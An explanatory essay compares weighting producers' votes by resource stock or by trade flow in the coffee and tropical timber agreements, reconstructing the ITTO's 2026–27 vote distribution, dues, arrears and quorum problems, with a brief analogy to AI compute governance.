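# Weighting producer votes by resource stock or by trade flow: from tropical timber to AI compute

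## Stocks, flows and votes in commodity agreements

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between countries that produce a raw material, such as coffee or tropical timber, and countries that consume it. A council of member governments runs the agreement, and countries that are more important to the commodity have more votes. Governments therefore have to decide how to measure importance. For producing countries, they have usually used exports. The International Tropical Timber Agreement, negotiated in 1983 and again in 1994 and 2006, is unusual because it also counts the tropical forest that a producer holds.

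### Stock and flow

A stock is a quantity that exists at one moment, while a flow builds up over a period. A flow figure therefore has to be given with its period to be meaningful.

Take an invented country with 1,000 million cubic metres of standing timber on 1 January. During the year its trees add 15 million cubic metres of growth, loggers fell 20 million, and fire and farming destroy another 5 million. Of the felled timber, exporters ship 8 million abroad and sawmills at home use the rest. The standing timber is the stock. Growth, felling, destruction and exports are all flows. One identity links the stock to the flows that change it:

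next year's stock = this year's stock + additions − losses

The country therefore starts the next year with 1,000 + 15 − 20 − 5 = 990 million cubic metres.

Exports are not a separate term in that sum, because the 8 million cubic metres exported are already included in the 20 million felled. The forest would have shrunk just as much if every log had stayed at home, so exports are a poor guide to how much timber a country has left. A second country with a forest a tenth of the size could export the same 8 million cubic metres and, with the same felling and destruction, have no forest left in a little over four years. A council that counted only exports would give the two countries equal weight, while one that counted only standing timber would initially give the first country ten times the weight of the second.

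### Two sides with 1,000 votes each

FAO's *International Commodity Bodies* (2012), a survey by the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, covers six organisations that administer commodity agreements for cocoa, coffee, grains, olive oil, sugar and tropical timber. By 2012 the agreements in force were mainly administrative, and members used them to consult one another, publish statistics and run development projects. Some earlier agreements had gone further. Under the natural rubber agreement, for instance, an international organisation intervened in the market with a buffer stock, a reserve of rubber used to steady the price.

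A council with powers of that kind can move money between producers and consumers, and neither side would join if the other could outvote it. The coffee agreement has 42 exporting members and only seven importing members, because the European Union counts as one. With one vote per member, the exporters would hold 86% of the votes. The agreement instead gives each side 1,000 votes to divide among its members. The figure is arbitrary, but it is large enough to divide in whole numbers, as the agreement allows no fractions of a vote.

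Agreements require a distributed majority, which a proposal must win on each side separately. If the council added the two sides' votes together, equal totals would protect neither side, since a united side would need only a few defectors from the other. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2019) requires at least 70% of the votes of the exporting members present and voting, and the same share for importing members. An earlier coffee agreement, in the text from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2007), had a weaker version, the "distributed simple majority vote", which required more than half of the votes cast on each side.

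With a 70% threshold, any group with more than 30% of the votes on its own side can block a decision. Even a small change of formula can therefore create a veto, for example by raising one producer from 28% to 32% of the producers' votes.

### Why producers' votes followed exports

Weighted voting became established in commodity organisations after the First World War. These bodies had narrow tasks, and governments could easily define voting weights from exports and imports.

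After the Second World War, governments tried to set common rules for all commodity agreements in one chapter of a charter for a new International Trade Organization. Negotiators revised a draft in New York in January and February 1947 and again in Geneva from April to August. The final conference, in Havana, ran from 21 November 1947 to 24 March 1948, according to New Zealand's parliamentary papers (AJHR 1948). The charter never took effect, but its chapter on commodities is still the clearest record of how negotiators of the period thought about votes in a commodity council.

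Article 63 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* covers control agreements, which restrict supply or regulate prices. Under it, the countries mainly interested in imports "shall, in decisions on substantive matters, have together a number of votes equal to" those of the countries mainly interested in export markets. Article 64 applies the same rule to voting on each Commodity Council. Neither article specifies how the exporters should divide their half of the votes, but the rule classifies countries by their role in trade, so a country that grows a great deal and exports little has no obvious place.

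The negotiators knew this, and Article 63 also entitles a country that has an interest in the commodity but fits neither class precisely to "an appropriate voice within such classes", though no one defined "appropriate" numerically. A note to an earlier draft shows that they meant large producers and consumers of the commodity that were not large exporters or importers.

The wheat agreement of the same years did specify numbers, giving 1,000 votes to exporting countries as a group and 1,000 to importing countries. An exporter's share was based on the quantity it had guaranteed to sell in the current crop year, and an importer's on the quantity it had guaranteed to buy. This match between votes and obligations is probably the best case for using a flow. If a council exists to regulate sales, the governments with the most sales at stake have the strongest claim to decide, and a country with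 vast wheat fields but no export commitment has given up nothing to earn a say.

Trade flows were also more convenient to use than resource stocks, because customs officers already record goods that cross borders, and each shipment is recorded in two countries. The coffee agreement builds on these records. Exporting members are responsible for the proper issue of certificates of origin, which identify where a consignment of coffee comes from, and importing members undertake to report what they re-export. If an exporter inflated its figures, its customers' records could reveal this. There are no comparable records for coffee trees or hectares of forest, because they never pass through a port.

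Article 57 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* lists protecting the world's natural resources "from unnecessary exhaustion" among the proper aims of commodity agreements. The charter's rule of equal votes for importers and exporters is in its section on control agreements, and Article 70 exempts agreements that relate solely to the conservation of exhaustible resources from that whole section. The trade-based voting rule therefore applied to agreements that regulated trade, and governments could choose another rule where conservation was the only purpose. The charter had no provision for an agreement with both purposes, which is roughly what the timber agreements became.

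### The coffee formula as a baseline

Coffee has one of the simplest export-only formulas, and the organisation that administers it publishes the working. Each exporting member has five basic votes, an equal share that does not depend on trade. The members divide the rest in proportion to the average volume of their coffee exports over the preceding four calendar years. With 42 exporting members, the basic votes take up 210 of the 1,000, and 790 remain:

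votes = 5 + 790 × (the country's average exports ÷ the average exports of all exporting members)

The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) lists the result rounded to a whole number. A selection of members shows the range of votes.

| Exporting member | Average yearly exports, 2021–24 (60-kg bags) | Share of exports | Basic votes | Proportional votes | Total |
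|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42,657,806 | 40.53% | 5 | 320 | 325 |
| Colombia | 11,792,325 | 11.20% | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Vietnam | 11,143,974 | 10.59% | 5 | 84 | 89 |
| Ethiopia | 4,548,506 | 4.32% | 5 | 34 | 39 |
| Gabon | 0 | 0.00% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All 42 members | 105,248,695 | 100% | 210 | 788 | 998 |

Rounding accounts for the two missing votes.

The equal share affects the distribution of votes more than its size suggests. Seventeen of the 42 members have only their five basic votes. Together they ship about 0.3% of the coffee and hold 85 votes, nine fewer than Colombia, which ships more than forty times as much as all of them combined. The equal share also leaves Brazil with about 33% of the votes, although it ships 41% of the exports. That is still above the 30% that blocks a distributed majority, so Brazil can stop any decision that goes to a vote. The European Union can do the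 same on the importing side. It accounts for 82% of importing members' coffee imports but has only 666 votes, because no member may hold two-thirds of its side's votes.

Exports also vary from year to year, so the formula averages them. Vietnam shipped 16.9 million bags in 2022 and 7.8 million in 2023, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025). The formula would have given Vietnam 129 votes on the 2022 figures alone and 69 on the 2023 figures alone. The four-year average gives it 89. A stock such as forest area seldom halves in a year, so a council that bases votes on a stock has less need to average. It is more likely to have the problem of relying on a measurement that is ten years old.

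Members can dispute the data. The organisation circulated its export and import figures in July 2025 and asked for corrections by 1 September, each with an official source. Some figures changed substantially, including the European Union's average imports, which were revised from 81.2 million bags in the July paper to 104.3 million in the October distribution. The European Union would have had 666 votes on either figure, because the ceiling applied to both.

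In principle, a government could gain influence by exporting more coffee, but it would have to export roughly 133,000 more bags (8,000 tonnes) a year for four years to gain one vote. It would also owe more, since members' contributions to the budget follow their votes. The amounts owing in the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) work out at £1,216 a vote, with India owing £72,960 on 60 votes and Gabon £6,080 on five. It would make no sense for a ministry to set its coffee policy to gain council votes. Any claim that a voting formula rewards a kind of behaviour has to consider whether the reward is large enough to influence that behaviour, and the claim is much stronger where votes carry money or binding quotas with them.

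Arrears, however, do change how votes are distributed. By March 2026 the organisation had suspended 14 exporting members for persistent arrears, including eleven from the group with only five votes each. Their 70 basic votes went into the proportional pool, which raised Brazil from 325 votes to 358 with no increase in its exports. A council meeting also requires the presence of members holding two-thirds of the votes on each side. The other exporters now hold only 642 of 1,000 votes, so Brazil can prevent a quorum by staying away.

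Governments have since revised the formula, but it is still based on exports. Article 13 of the successor treaty, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), keeps the five basic votes and divides the remainder half by export volume and half by export value. This helps countries whose coffee sells at a high price, but not a country with many coffee trees and few sales, because volume and value are both flows. The older formula still applies for now. Under the International Coffee Organization's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025), the 2007 treaty runs to 1 February 2028 unless the new one enters into force first. The European Union signed the new treaty only on 21 July 2026, according to the notice in the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2026).

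### When holdings count as well as sales

Leaving stocks out of the vote weighting is easy to defend for coffee, because the council has no forest to save and growers can replant. It is harder to defend for timber, because the trade draws on forests that much of the world wants left standing. FAO reflects this difference in how it describes the membership of the organisations it surveyed. For cocoa, coffee, olive oil and sugar, it gives the members' share of production, consumption or trade, which are all flows. For tropical timber, it gives their share of both the trade (about 90%) and the world's tropical forests (about 80%).

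The cases are meant to show what changes when votes depend on a country's holdings as well as its exports. Some countries will gain votes and others will lose them, and the coffee figures indicate roughly how large a shift must be to change who can block a decision. Holdings also raise problems that exports mostly avoid, such as who measures them, how often, and whether the country where a resource is located also controls it.

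An international AI agency would face the same choice, because some states make AI chips and others run them. Votes based on chip output, a flow, would favour the makers, while votes based on installed compute, a stock, would favour the states where the chips operate.

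## The tropical timber formula: forest area beside exports

Governments adopted the first timber agreement in Geneva in November 1983. It created the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), whose council has the same two sides as the coffee council, each with 1,000 votes, but the producers divide their half differently. Article 10 of the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) distributes 400 of their votes equally, 300 according to forests and 300 according to exports.

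The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* defined a producer as a country that had tropical forest or exported more tropical timber by volume than it imported, so a country could be a producer without exporting any timber. Under an export-only formula, a forested country that sold nothing abroad would have had only its equal share of the votes, like the seventeen coffee exporters with five votes each. Each consumer has 10 votes plus a share of the rest based on the volume of its net imports, regardless of its forest area.

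### The three parts of a producer's vote

The 400 equal votes are first divided among three regions, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, which receive 133⅓ each. Each region's producing members then split its share equally, so a country gets more votes in a region with few members. An annex to the 1983 agreement lists 36 prospective producers and the votes each would hold. Each of the eight in Asia-Pacific would get 16.7 equal votes, and each of the sixteen in Latin America would get 8.3. The annex gives Haiti, El Salvador and Trinidad and Tobago 8 votes each, so their forests and exports added almost no votes.

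The other 600 votes follow what a country has and what it sells:

votes = equal share + 300 × (the country's forest ÷ all producers' forest) + 300 × (the country's average net exports ÷ all producers' average net exports)

Timber votes follow the value of a country's exports minus its imports, averaged over three years, whereas coffee votes followed the number of bags shipped. A country that turns its logs into plywood before selling them earns more votes from the same trees, which suited an agreement that also aimed to encourage processing in producing countries. Because imports are subtracted, a country whose mills import logs and export plywood earns votes only for the difference in value, not for the imported timber.

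For exports, Article 10 specifies the most recent three years with definitive figures, but it sets no date or unit for the forest figures. A council could therefore use an old survey without breaking the rule. Hectares are the natural reading, but a government could have argued for cubic metres of standing timber. Trade figures are also easier to keep current. ITTO's *Time-series data on tropical timber released* describes a questionnaire that ITTO shares with FAO, Eurostat and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covering 16 primary products such as logs, sawnwood, veneer and plywood.

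In the 1983 annex, Indonesia had 139 votes, Brazil 130 and Malaysia 126. The most important decisions needed a "special vote", which required two-thirds of the votes cast by producers, 60% of those cast by consumers, and the support of at least half the voting members on each side. If every producer voted, none of the three could block such a decision alone, but their combined 395 votes were enough to do so. Amendments needed the support of members holding 85% of all producer votes, so any two of the three could block one. The agreement could definitively enter into force only if 12 producing governments with at least 550 votes joined. Without the three largest, the others would have needed 550 of the remaining 605 votes.

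### The African pool

Paragraph 3 of Article 10 then pools the votes that the formula gives to African producers and divides them equally among those countries. Any leftover votes are given out one at a time, starting with the country that had the most before pooling.

In the 1983 annex, for example, the twelve African countries had 243 votes in total, which is 20 each with three left over. Gabon, Ivory Coast and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) have 21 votes and the other nine have 20, so those three must have ranked highest under the ordinary formula. The annex does not give the countries' votes before pooling, but after pooling Zaire had only one vote more than each of those nine, however large its lead had been.

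Equal division does not reduce Africa's total. Zaire's forest still shifted votes from Brazil and Indonesia to Africa, but Zaire shared the gain with eleven other governments. Votes from exports are shared in the same way, so a large African timber exporter gains almost nothing over a neighbour that exports none. Article 10 does not explain why one region is treated differently. Equal division would have spared African governments an argument over whose forest figures to believe, though that is a guess at the motive.

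### What counts as forest

The forest votes depend on a definition, which governments have changed once.

| Agreement | Forest that earns votes | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | "productive closed broadleaved forests", as FAO defines them | Article 10(4) |
| 1994 | The same | Article 10(4) |
| 2006 | "natural closed forests and forest plantations" between the Tropics of Cancer and Capricorn | Article 2(12) |

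The *International Tropical Timber Agreement 1994* (1994) repeated the 400–300–300 split, the African rule and the forest definition almost word for word. In the old definition, "closed" rules out open woodland with scattered trees, and "broadleaved" rules out pines and other conifers. "Productive" appears to limit the count to forest that could supply timber. If so, a government would have received no votes for forest too steep or too strictly protected to log.

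The current text is the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2006), negotiated at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). It keeps the split and the African rule, but drops "productive" and "broadleaved" from the forest definition, along with the reference to FAO. Protected forest, natural pine forest and plantations can now earn votes. If area is the measure, a hectare of plantation earns as many votes as a hectare of rainforest, so a government that cleared natural forest and planted timber trees on the same land would keep its forest votes.

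ITTO's handbook notes that four members, Brazil, India, Mexico and Myanmar, have some territory outside the tropics. On a strict reading of the limit to tropical forests, their forests in that territory should not count.

The 2006 negotiators also made a less visible change to the export votes. The earlier agreements defined tropical timber as "non-coniferous tropical wood for industrial uses", and the new one omits "non-coniferous", so pine logs and planks from tropical countries can also count as exports. Votes now last for two years instead of one. A consumer's votes may not rise by more than 5% from one period to the next, but producers have no such limit.

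UNCTAD's *Preparation of a Successor Agreement to the International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* (2004) sets out proposals from the preparatory committee, with square brackets around wording that needed further discussion. The whole forest definition is in brackets, with a second pair around "closed broadleaved". Deleting those two words would have left "productive forests as defined by the Food and Agriculture Organization", which includes open woodland and excludes forest that cannot supply timber. Negotiators instead agreed on a definition that excludes open woodland and includes forest that cannot supply timber.

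The 2006 agreement does not define "closed", and the choice of canopy threshold matters. In a survey of its members' forests, ITTO counted forest as closed if the canopy covered at least 60% of the ground, but used 40% for India because it had no data at 60%. These thresholds were for the survey, not for allocating votes, but they show how easily the same term can be defined differently for two countries.

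### Membership and definition in the 2012 votes

The 2006 agreement entered into force on 7 December 2011, when many producers had not joined. The International Tropical Timber Council's *Entry into Force of the International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2012) proposes votes for the 25 producers that had completed the procedures for joining. Brazil, Colombia, the Central African Republic and Nigeria had signed but not ratified. Thailand, Bolivia, Suriname, Vanuatu and Venezuela had not signed, and Trinidad and Tobago was waiting for the council to settle the terms of accession.

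Members' contributions follow their votes, so the budget shows roughly how many votes the missing countries had held. Under the old agreement, the four countries that had signed but not ratified owed 11.37% of the 2012 budget, which corresponds to about 227 of the 2,000 votes that producers and consumers hold in total. The other absent members owed $475,013, which corresponds to about 129 votes, of which Egypt and Nepal, both consumers, would account for roughly 20. About a third of the old producer votes therefore belonged to governments outside the new agreement. Sharing that third among the remaining producers would have raised their votes by half on average, even with no change to the definition of forest.

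Comparing India with Mexico helps to separate the two effects. When a country with a large forest joins, every other member's forest votes shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. A change in the definition can alter that ratio because it adds more forest in one country than in another. The table shows the published totals minus the equal share, which leaves forest and export votes combined.

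| | 1983 annex | 2012 proposal | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, total votes | 32 | 47 | 28 |
| India, without equal share | 15.3 | 30.3 | 14.7 |
| Mexico, total votes | 13 | 47 | 24 |
| Mexico, without equal share | 4.7 | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| Mexico as a percentage of India (without equal share) | 30% | 92% | 94% |

Between 2012 and 2026–27 the definition stayed the same while Brazil and others joined. The change in membership can explain nearly all of the votes that India and Mexico lost. Both lost about half of their forest and export votes, and the ratio between them hardly changed. India's total fell by 19 votes, about 16 from the forest and export terms and 3 because ten members instead of eight shared Asia-Pacific's equal votes.

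Between 1983 and 2012 the ratio tripled. The new definition should produce a change of this kind, because Mexico has extensive pine forests, which "broadleaved" excluded and the 2006 wording admits. Mexico had a third as many forest and export votes as Colombia in 1983, and has slightly more in 2026–27. The definition may not account for the whole change, though. Surveys improved and forests were lost in the nearly three decades between the two sets of figures, and India may have had some export votes in 1983.

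### Reconstructing the 2026–27 votes

The International Tropical Timber Council (2026) published the current distribution of votes among 37 producers in the report of its October 2025 session. Brazil has 133 votes, Indonesia 100 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 21, the same as Mali. The table gives only each country's total, so any split between forest and export votes is a reconstruction.

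The equal share gives 9.5 votes to each of the 14 African producers, 13.3 to each of the 10 in Asia-Pacific, and 10.3 to each of the 13 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Calculating the forest votes requires an estimate of each country's share of the forest. ITTO's survey, with figures from about 2010, lists 520 million hectares for Brazil, 154 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 94 million for Indonesia, out of 1,420 million for the ITTO members it covers. Brazil's 36.6% share is worth about 110 of the 300 forest votes. Subtracting its forest votes and equal share from Brazil's published total should leave its export votes.

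| Producer | Equal share | Forest votes (estimated) | Export votes (remainder) | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 10.3 | 109.9 | 12.9 | 133 |
| Indonesia | 13.3 | 19.9 | 66.8 | 100 |
| India | 13.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 28 |
| Peru | 10.3 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 27 |
| Mexico | 10.3 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 24 |
| Colombia | 10.3 | 12.7 | 0.1 | 23 |

The estimate could have been badly wrong because the forest areas are fifteen years old, the list of members has changed since, and the survey's totals cover all forest, whereas the treaty counts only closed forest and plantations. For India, Mexico and Colombia, however, the equal share and the forest votes add up almost exactly to the published total, leaving no export votes. This is expected for countries with no net exports of tropical timber, and ITTO's handbook confirms that several producers are net importers. Poor estimates of forest shares would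 probably have left a large or negative remainder for at least one of the three.

The export column is less certain because any error in the forest column carries over into it. If the true forest total were 10% larger or smaller, Brazil's export votes could be anywhere from 1 to 23. Indonesia's would stay between 65 and 69, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of its votes come from exports. Only about 123 of Brazil's published votes fall outside the equal share, so its share of the forest that the council counted cannot be much above 41%.

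The votes seem to follow total national forest area more closely than the treaty's wording would suggest. Colombia lies wholly within the tropics, while India and Mexico extend well beyond them. If the secretariat counted only tropical forest, India and Mexico should have fewer votes per hectare of national forest than Colombia. Yet all three have about 0.21 or 0.22 votes per million hectares, excluding the equal share.

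The African votes also suggest this. Africa's pool of 291 votes gave each of the 14 members 20, with 11 left over. Every member except Benin, Liberia and Togo got one of the extra votes, so Mali must have ranked above Liberia before pooling. Mali is mostly desert and dry savanna, whereas Liberia has rainforest and exports timber. That order is hard to explain if only closed forest and plantations count, and easier if open woodland does too. Both clues come from rounded totals, and the secretariat's area figures would settle the question.

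### Forest alone or exports alone

The same estimates show roughly how the votes would be distributed if the council used only one measure. The table keeps the 400 equal votes and allocates the other 600 entirely by forest area or entirely by exports. It leaves out the African rule for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to show how many votes the country loses under that rule.

| Producer | Present formula | Forest only | Exports only |
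|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 133 | 230 | 36 |
| Indonesia | 100 | 53 | 147 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 14 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, without pooling | at least 42 | 75 | at least 10 |

Forests and exports have equal weight in the formula, so each country's present total is the midpoint of the other two columns. Brazil would have four times as many votes as Indonesia if only forest counted, and about a quarter as many if only exports did. With both counted, they are within 33 votes of each other. India gets half its votes from forest, and would have little more than its equal share without those votes.

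The equal votes also matter. If the council abolished them and distributed all 1,000 votes by forest area, Brazil would have about 366, more than a third and enough to block a special vote alone, as it can block decisions in the coffee council. If the council distributed them all by exports, Indonesia would have about 223 and Brazil 43. Under the present formula, both are well short of a veto.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the second-largest forest in ITTO's survey. Without counting exports, its equal share and forest votes come to 42, twice the 21 votes it receives. Its forest supplies about a fifth of the 158 votes that African producers earn from forests and exports combined. After pooling, it and Mali each get about 11 of those 158 votes.

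Pooling also removes most of the reward for keeping forest. If a new survey found another 50 million hectares of forest, almost the area of Spain, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the country would earn about nine more forest votes but keep less than one after sharing with 13 neighbours. Brazil would gain six or seven votes from the same discovery. Both gains are too small to shape a country's land policy. In Africa, though, the formula also gives a government almost no reason to report its forest accurately, because an error in either direction would barely change its vote.

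### Who wanted forests counted

The published histories do not name the government or group that proposed the forest votes. ITTO's handbook traces the agreement to 1976, when UNCTAD added tropical timber to the commodities for which it hoped to arrange agreements. According to the handbook, concern about deforestation had made conservation at least as important in the negotiations as trade by the time the agreement took effect. The handbook describes the voting structure as a source of cooperation between producers and consumers, but does not explain why 300 of the producers' votes should depend on forests, as many as depend on exports.

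The handbook's emphasis on conservation also needs some caution, because it is the organisation's own account, written 25 years later. By the organisation's own count, six of the eight objectives of 1983 were about trade. The wording of the time fits a commercial motive at least as well. If only "productive" forest counted, countries gained votes for timber they could sell in future. One of the agreement's objectives was "continuity of supplies", and on this reading the export votes represented current suppliers and the forest votes future ones. Dropping "productive" in 2006 brought the formula closer to conservation, although admitting plantations did not.

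Brazil stood to gain from the forest votes because it has far more forest than any other producer and, on the 2026–27 estimate, modest exports. That is not evidence that Brazil asked for them.

The introduction to the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement 1994* (1994) describes the later negotiations but does not mention how producers should divide their votes. It reports separate proposals from producers and consumers, a main committee that met in closed session, and an informal contact group for the hardest issues. The 1994 agreement kept the formula unchanged.

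The voting rules were still unsettled late in the following round. UNCTAD's *Preparation of a Successor Agreement to the International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* (2005) lists the articles that delegates had informally approved by July 2005. The list omits Article 2, which now contains the forest definition, and Article 10. In six approved articles, the words "by special vote" remained in brackets, pending "the discussion on votes". The working paper does not identify who wanted the wider definition of forest. Delegates finished the text in January 2006.

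Governments will have another chance to reconsider the formula when they negotiate a successor to the 2006 agreement, which they have extended to 6 December 2029. The International Tropical Timber Council's *Matters Pertaining to Article 44 of the International Tropical Timber Agreement* (2024) includes a tentative timetable in which formal talks begin in the third quarter of 2027. The working group preparing for those talks has listed votes and contributions among its topics for 2026.

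## The timber votes in practice: changes, dues and quorum

The International Tropical Timber Council approved the distribution of votes for 2026–27 in October 2025, and no member commented on it. Compared with 2025, only 22 of the 1,000 producer votes moved between producers, and 26 of the 37 producers kept the same number.

| Producer | 2025 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 24 | 37 | +13 |
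| Indonesia | 95 | 100 | +5 |
| Thailand | 47 | 48 | +1 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Madagascar and Mali (each) | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Brazil | 134 | 133 | −1 |
| Myanmar | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Ecuador | 21 | 20 | −1 |
| Papua New Guinea | 42 | 39 | −3 |
| Malaysia | 61 | 45 | −16 |
| The other 26 producers together | 491 | 491 | 0 |

### Trade moved the votes

The same 37 countries were producers in both periods, so their equal shares did not change. Any change in a country's votes had to come from its forests or exports, and forests cannot explain the two largest changes, Malaysia's loss and Vietnam's gain. Based on the areas in ITTO's survey, a million hectares of forest adds about 0.21 votes. Malaysia would have had to lose about 76 million hectares to lose 16 votes, but the country covers about 33 million. Vietnam, which is about the same size, would have had to gain more than 60 million.

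If exports cause the swings, the vote totals of India, Mexico and Colombia should hold steady, because on the earlier estimates these countries have practically no export votes. Their totals were 28, 24 and 23 in both periods.

Sixteen votes correspond to 5.3% of all producers' net exports. That is a large loss under a formula that averages three years, but it could have happened without a collapse in Malaysia's timber trade. A country's share also falls when its rivals sell more, and net exports can swing much further than exports or imports do. Suppose a country exports timber worth $100 million and imports $80 million. If its exports rise to $110 million and its imports fall to $75 million, its net exports rise by 75%, from $20 million to $35 million. Countries that process a lot of imported wood therefore tend to have unsteady votes, which may partly explain the changes in Vietnam's.

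Twenty-two consumer votes also changed hands, the same number as among producers, although consumers' votes might have been expected to move more because those above the basic ten depend entirely on imports. The 5% rule, which limits increases for consumers but not for producers, is probably the reason. China went from 320 to 336 and South Korea from 60 to 63, both rises of exactly 5%, and the United States went from 79 to 82, the most the rule allowed in whole votes. Vietnam, a producer, would have stopped at 25 under the same rule.

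The contrast between Malaysia and Brazil is much wider over a longer period. In the annex to the 1983 agreement, Malaysia had 126 votes and Brazil 130. Excluding the equal share, Malaysia has since gone from 109 votes to 32, and Brazil from 122 to 123. Over those four decades, governments widened the definition of forest and other producers joined. These changes may have cancelled out in Brazil's figure, so it does not show that Brazil's forest stayed the same.

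The forest votes could have stayed steady even if the forests shrank, for three reasons. First, a producer has to lose about 4.7 million hectares of forest, an area larger than Denmark, before it loses one vote. Second, the treaty sets no date for the forest figures, so the secretariat could have used the same areas for both tables. Third, votes depend on each producer's share of the total, so if every producer lost a tenth of its forest, no country's forest votes would change. A council that wanted its votes to reflect the overall loss of tropical forest would need a different formula, because this one reflects only differences in how fast producers lose it.

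### What a forest vote costs

Dues are set by votes, so a producer pays more if it holds votes for its forest. For 2025 the council charged producers $3,280,248, or about $3,280 a vote. Consumers paid more, about $3,880 a vote. Brazil's 134 votes cost it roughly $440,000, of which about $360,000 was for its forest. India owed about $92,000, half of it for forest and, on the estimates, none for exports.

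Dues based on exports adjust to some extent as a country's trade changes. At the 2025 rate, Malaysia's fall to 45 votes saves it $52,000 a year, and Vietnam, whose net exports have grown, pays $43,000 more. Under dues based on forest, a government owes the same amount whether its forest brings in timber revenue, tourists or nothing, so a government that closes a forest to logging loses the timber income without lowering its dues.

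In Africa, the pooling rule spreads dues as well as votes among member countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 21 votes in 2025 and owed about $69,000. Without pooling, it would have had at least 42 votes and owed about $138,000. Other African members pay the difference. Togo's equal share alone would have cost it about $31,000, but its 20 votes cost $66,000, and most of the extra is for forests and exports in other countries.

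These sums are small for a national treasury but large compared with what some producers receive in return. In October 2025 Brazil had one small project under way with ITTO money. One of the Brazilian projects still waiting for a donor needed $498,400, not much more than Brazil's annual dues.

### Why producers fell behind

By mid-September 2025 producers had paid 32% of that year's dues and consumers 90%. With unpaid dues from earlier years, producers owed $12.0 million, more than three and a half years of their dues. African members have the worst record. Sheam Satkuru, ITTO's executive director, told the council in October 2025 that only one of the 14 was up to date. In May 2024 she had counted three in good standing, according to the minutes in the International Tropical Timber Council's *Report of the Preparatory Working Group* (2024), and some of the other eleven had not paid for six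 years or more.

Forest votes increase members' dues, so they may be part of the reason fewer African members are paid up, but several facts suggest they are not a large part. Forest votes are as old as the organisation, and Africa's total hardly changed while the number of paid-up African members was falling. Every African member owes dues on 20 or 21 votes, so differences in forest size cannot explain which of them pay. African producers are also charged less than the others, with about 21 votes each against an average of 31 elsewhere. Yet if good standing means eligibility to vote, only three of the 14 African producers could vote in May 2024, against 16 of the 23 in other regions.

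Members' most common explanation is that they get too little back. Producers once expected that paying dues would lead to funded projects. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *61st Session of the International Tropical Timber Council* (2025) reports that ITTO's new fundraising method had raised $17 million since 2019 and left 30 projects unfunded. It also notes that the organisation discovered in 2015 that it had lost $18 million in two failed investments. Brazil's delegate told the finance committee that the dues were becoming harder to justify without project funding. A sympathetic consumer delegate asked how producers could defend paying "if their projects are never funded".

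Paying off arrears becomes harder to justify once a country is several years behind. Members in arrears may not submit project proposals. An African member that had missed six years would owe about $400,000 before interest. It would have to pay that to apply for a grant of about the same size, which it might never receive. In October 2025, thirteen forestry projects were waiting for finance, and the median project needed about $497,000. The council tried to ease the rule by letting members submit a limited number of proposals after a partial payment, but it didn't guarantee funding for them, and by October 2025 no country had qualified.

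Cameroon does not fit this explanation well. South Korea had pledged money for a Cameroonian project on condition that Cameroon dealt with its arrears. Satkuru's staff contacted the government twice but still had no payment plan. The pledge was evidently not enough of an incentive, at least after the debt had built up.

The other obvious explanation is inability to pay, which may apply to some governments. According to minutes published by the International Tropical Timber Council, Jorge Malleux of Peru, then the producers' spokesperson, said in 2023 that a whole continent could not pay, and mentioned the financial crisis and the pandemic. But when the same working group surveyed members about the future of the agreement, 17 of the 37 producers did not respond, even after two deadline extensions. Answering a survey takes almost no money, so loss of interest must explain a good part of the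 silence, and probably a good part of the arrears too.

On this evidence, the forest votes are at most a minor cause of unpaid dues. They add to dues that many producers stopped paying for other reasons. The link between votes and dues matters more than the choice of measure, because an export-only formula would have charged producers the same total and divided it differently among them.

### The 2024 extension vote

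Arrears had a much greater effect on the votes than trade did. In May 2024 the council voted by correspondence on extending the 2006 agreement to December 2029. Only 19 of the 37 producers were eligible. Sixteen, holding 799 votes, voted in favour, and the other three, holding 201, did not vote. Those figures add up to 1,000, so the votes of the 18 ineligible producers must have gone to the 19 eligible ones.

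The minutes do not name the countries, but the 2025 table gives a rough minimum for the number of votes redistributed. Eleven African members together hold at least 225 votes, and even the seven smallest producers elsewhere hold 88. At least 310 votes therefore moved to paid-up members, about fourteen times as many as between the 2025 and 2026–27 tables. Eligible producers' votes rose by at least 45% on average.

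An increase of that size can create a veto. Extending the agreement takes a special vote. On the 2025 table Brazil and Indonesia together have 229 votes, well short of the third they would need to block one. If both were eligible in 2024 and the increase was proportional, they would have had about 333, almost exactly a third. The gain would have come from other producers' unpaid dues rather than from Brazil's and Indonesia's own forests or exports. It would not have raised the two countries' dues, because the council assesses dues on the full table.

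None of this affected the result. No member voted against the extension, and 35 of the 36 eligible consumers supported it with 989 votes. If the three silent producers had all voted no, the proposal would still have had almost 80% of the producer votes.

### A quorum in Panama

The council then had difficulty reaching a quorum of producers. When its session opened in Panama City on 27 October 2025, the 14 producers accounted for held 474 votes, but a quorum required 19 producers with a total of 667 votes. Consumers met their requirement on the first day.

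Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 22 producers with 697 votes were present by Wednesday. The International Tropical Timber Council's official record attributes the quorum partly to a rule that lowers the requirement to a simple majority on the third day. If the bulletin's figures are correct, the producers had passed the ordinary threshold anyway.

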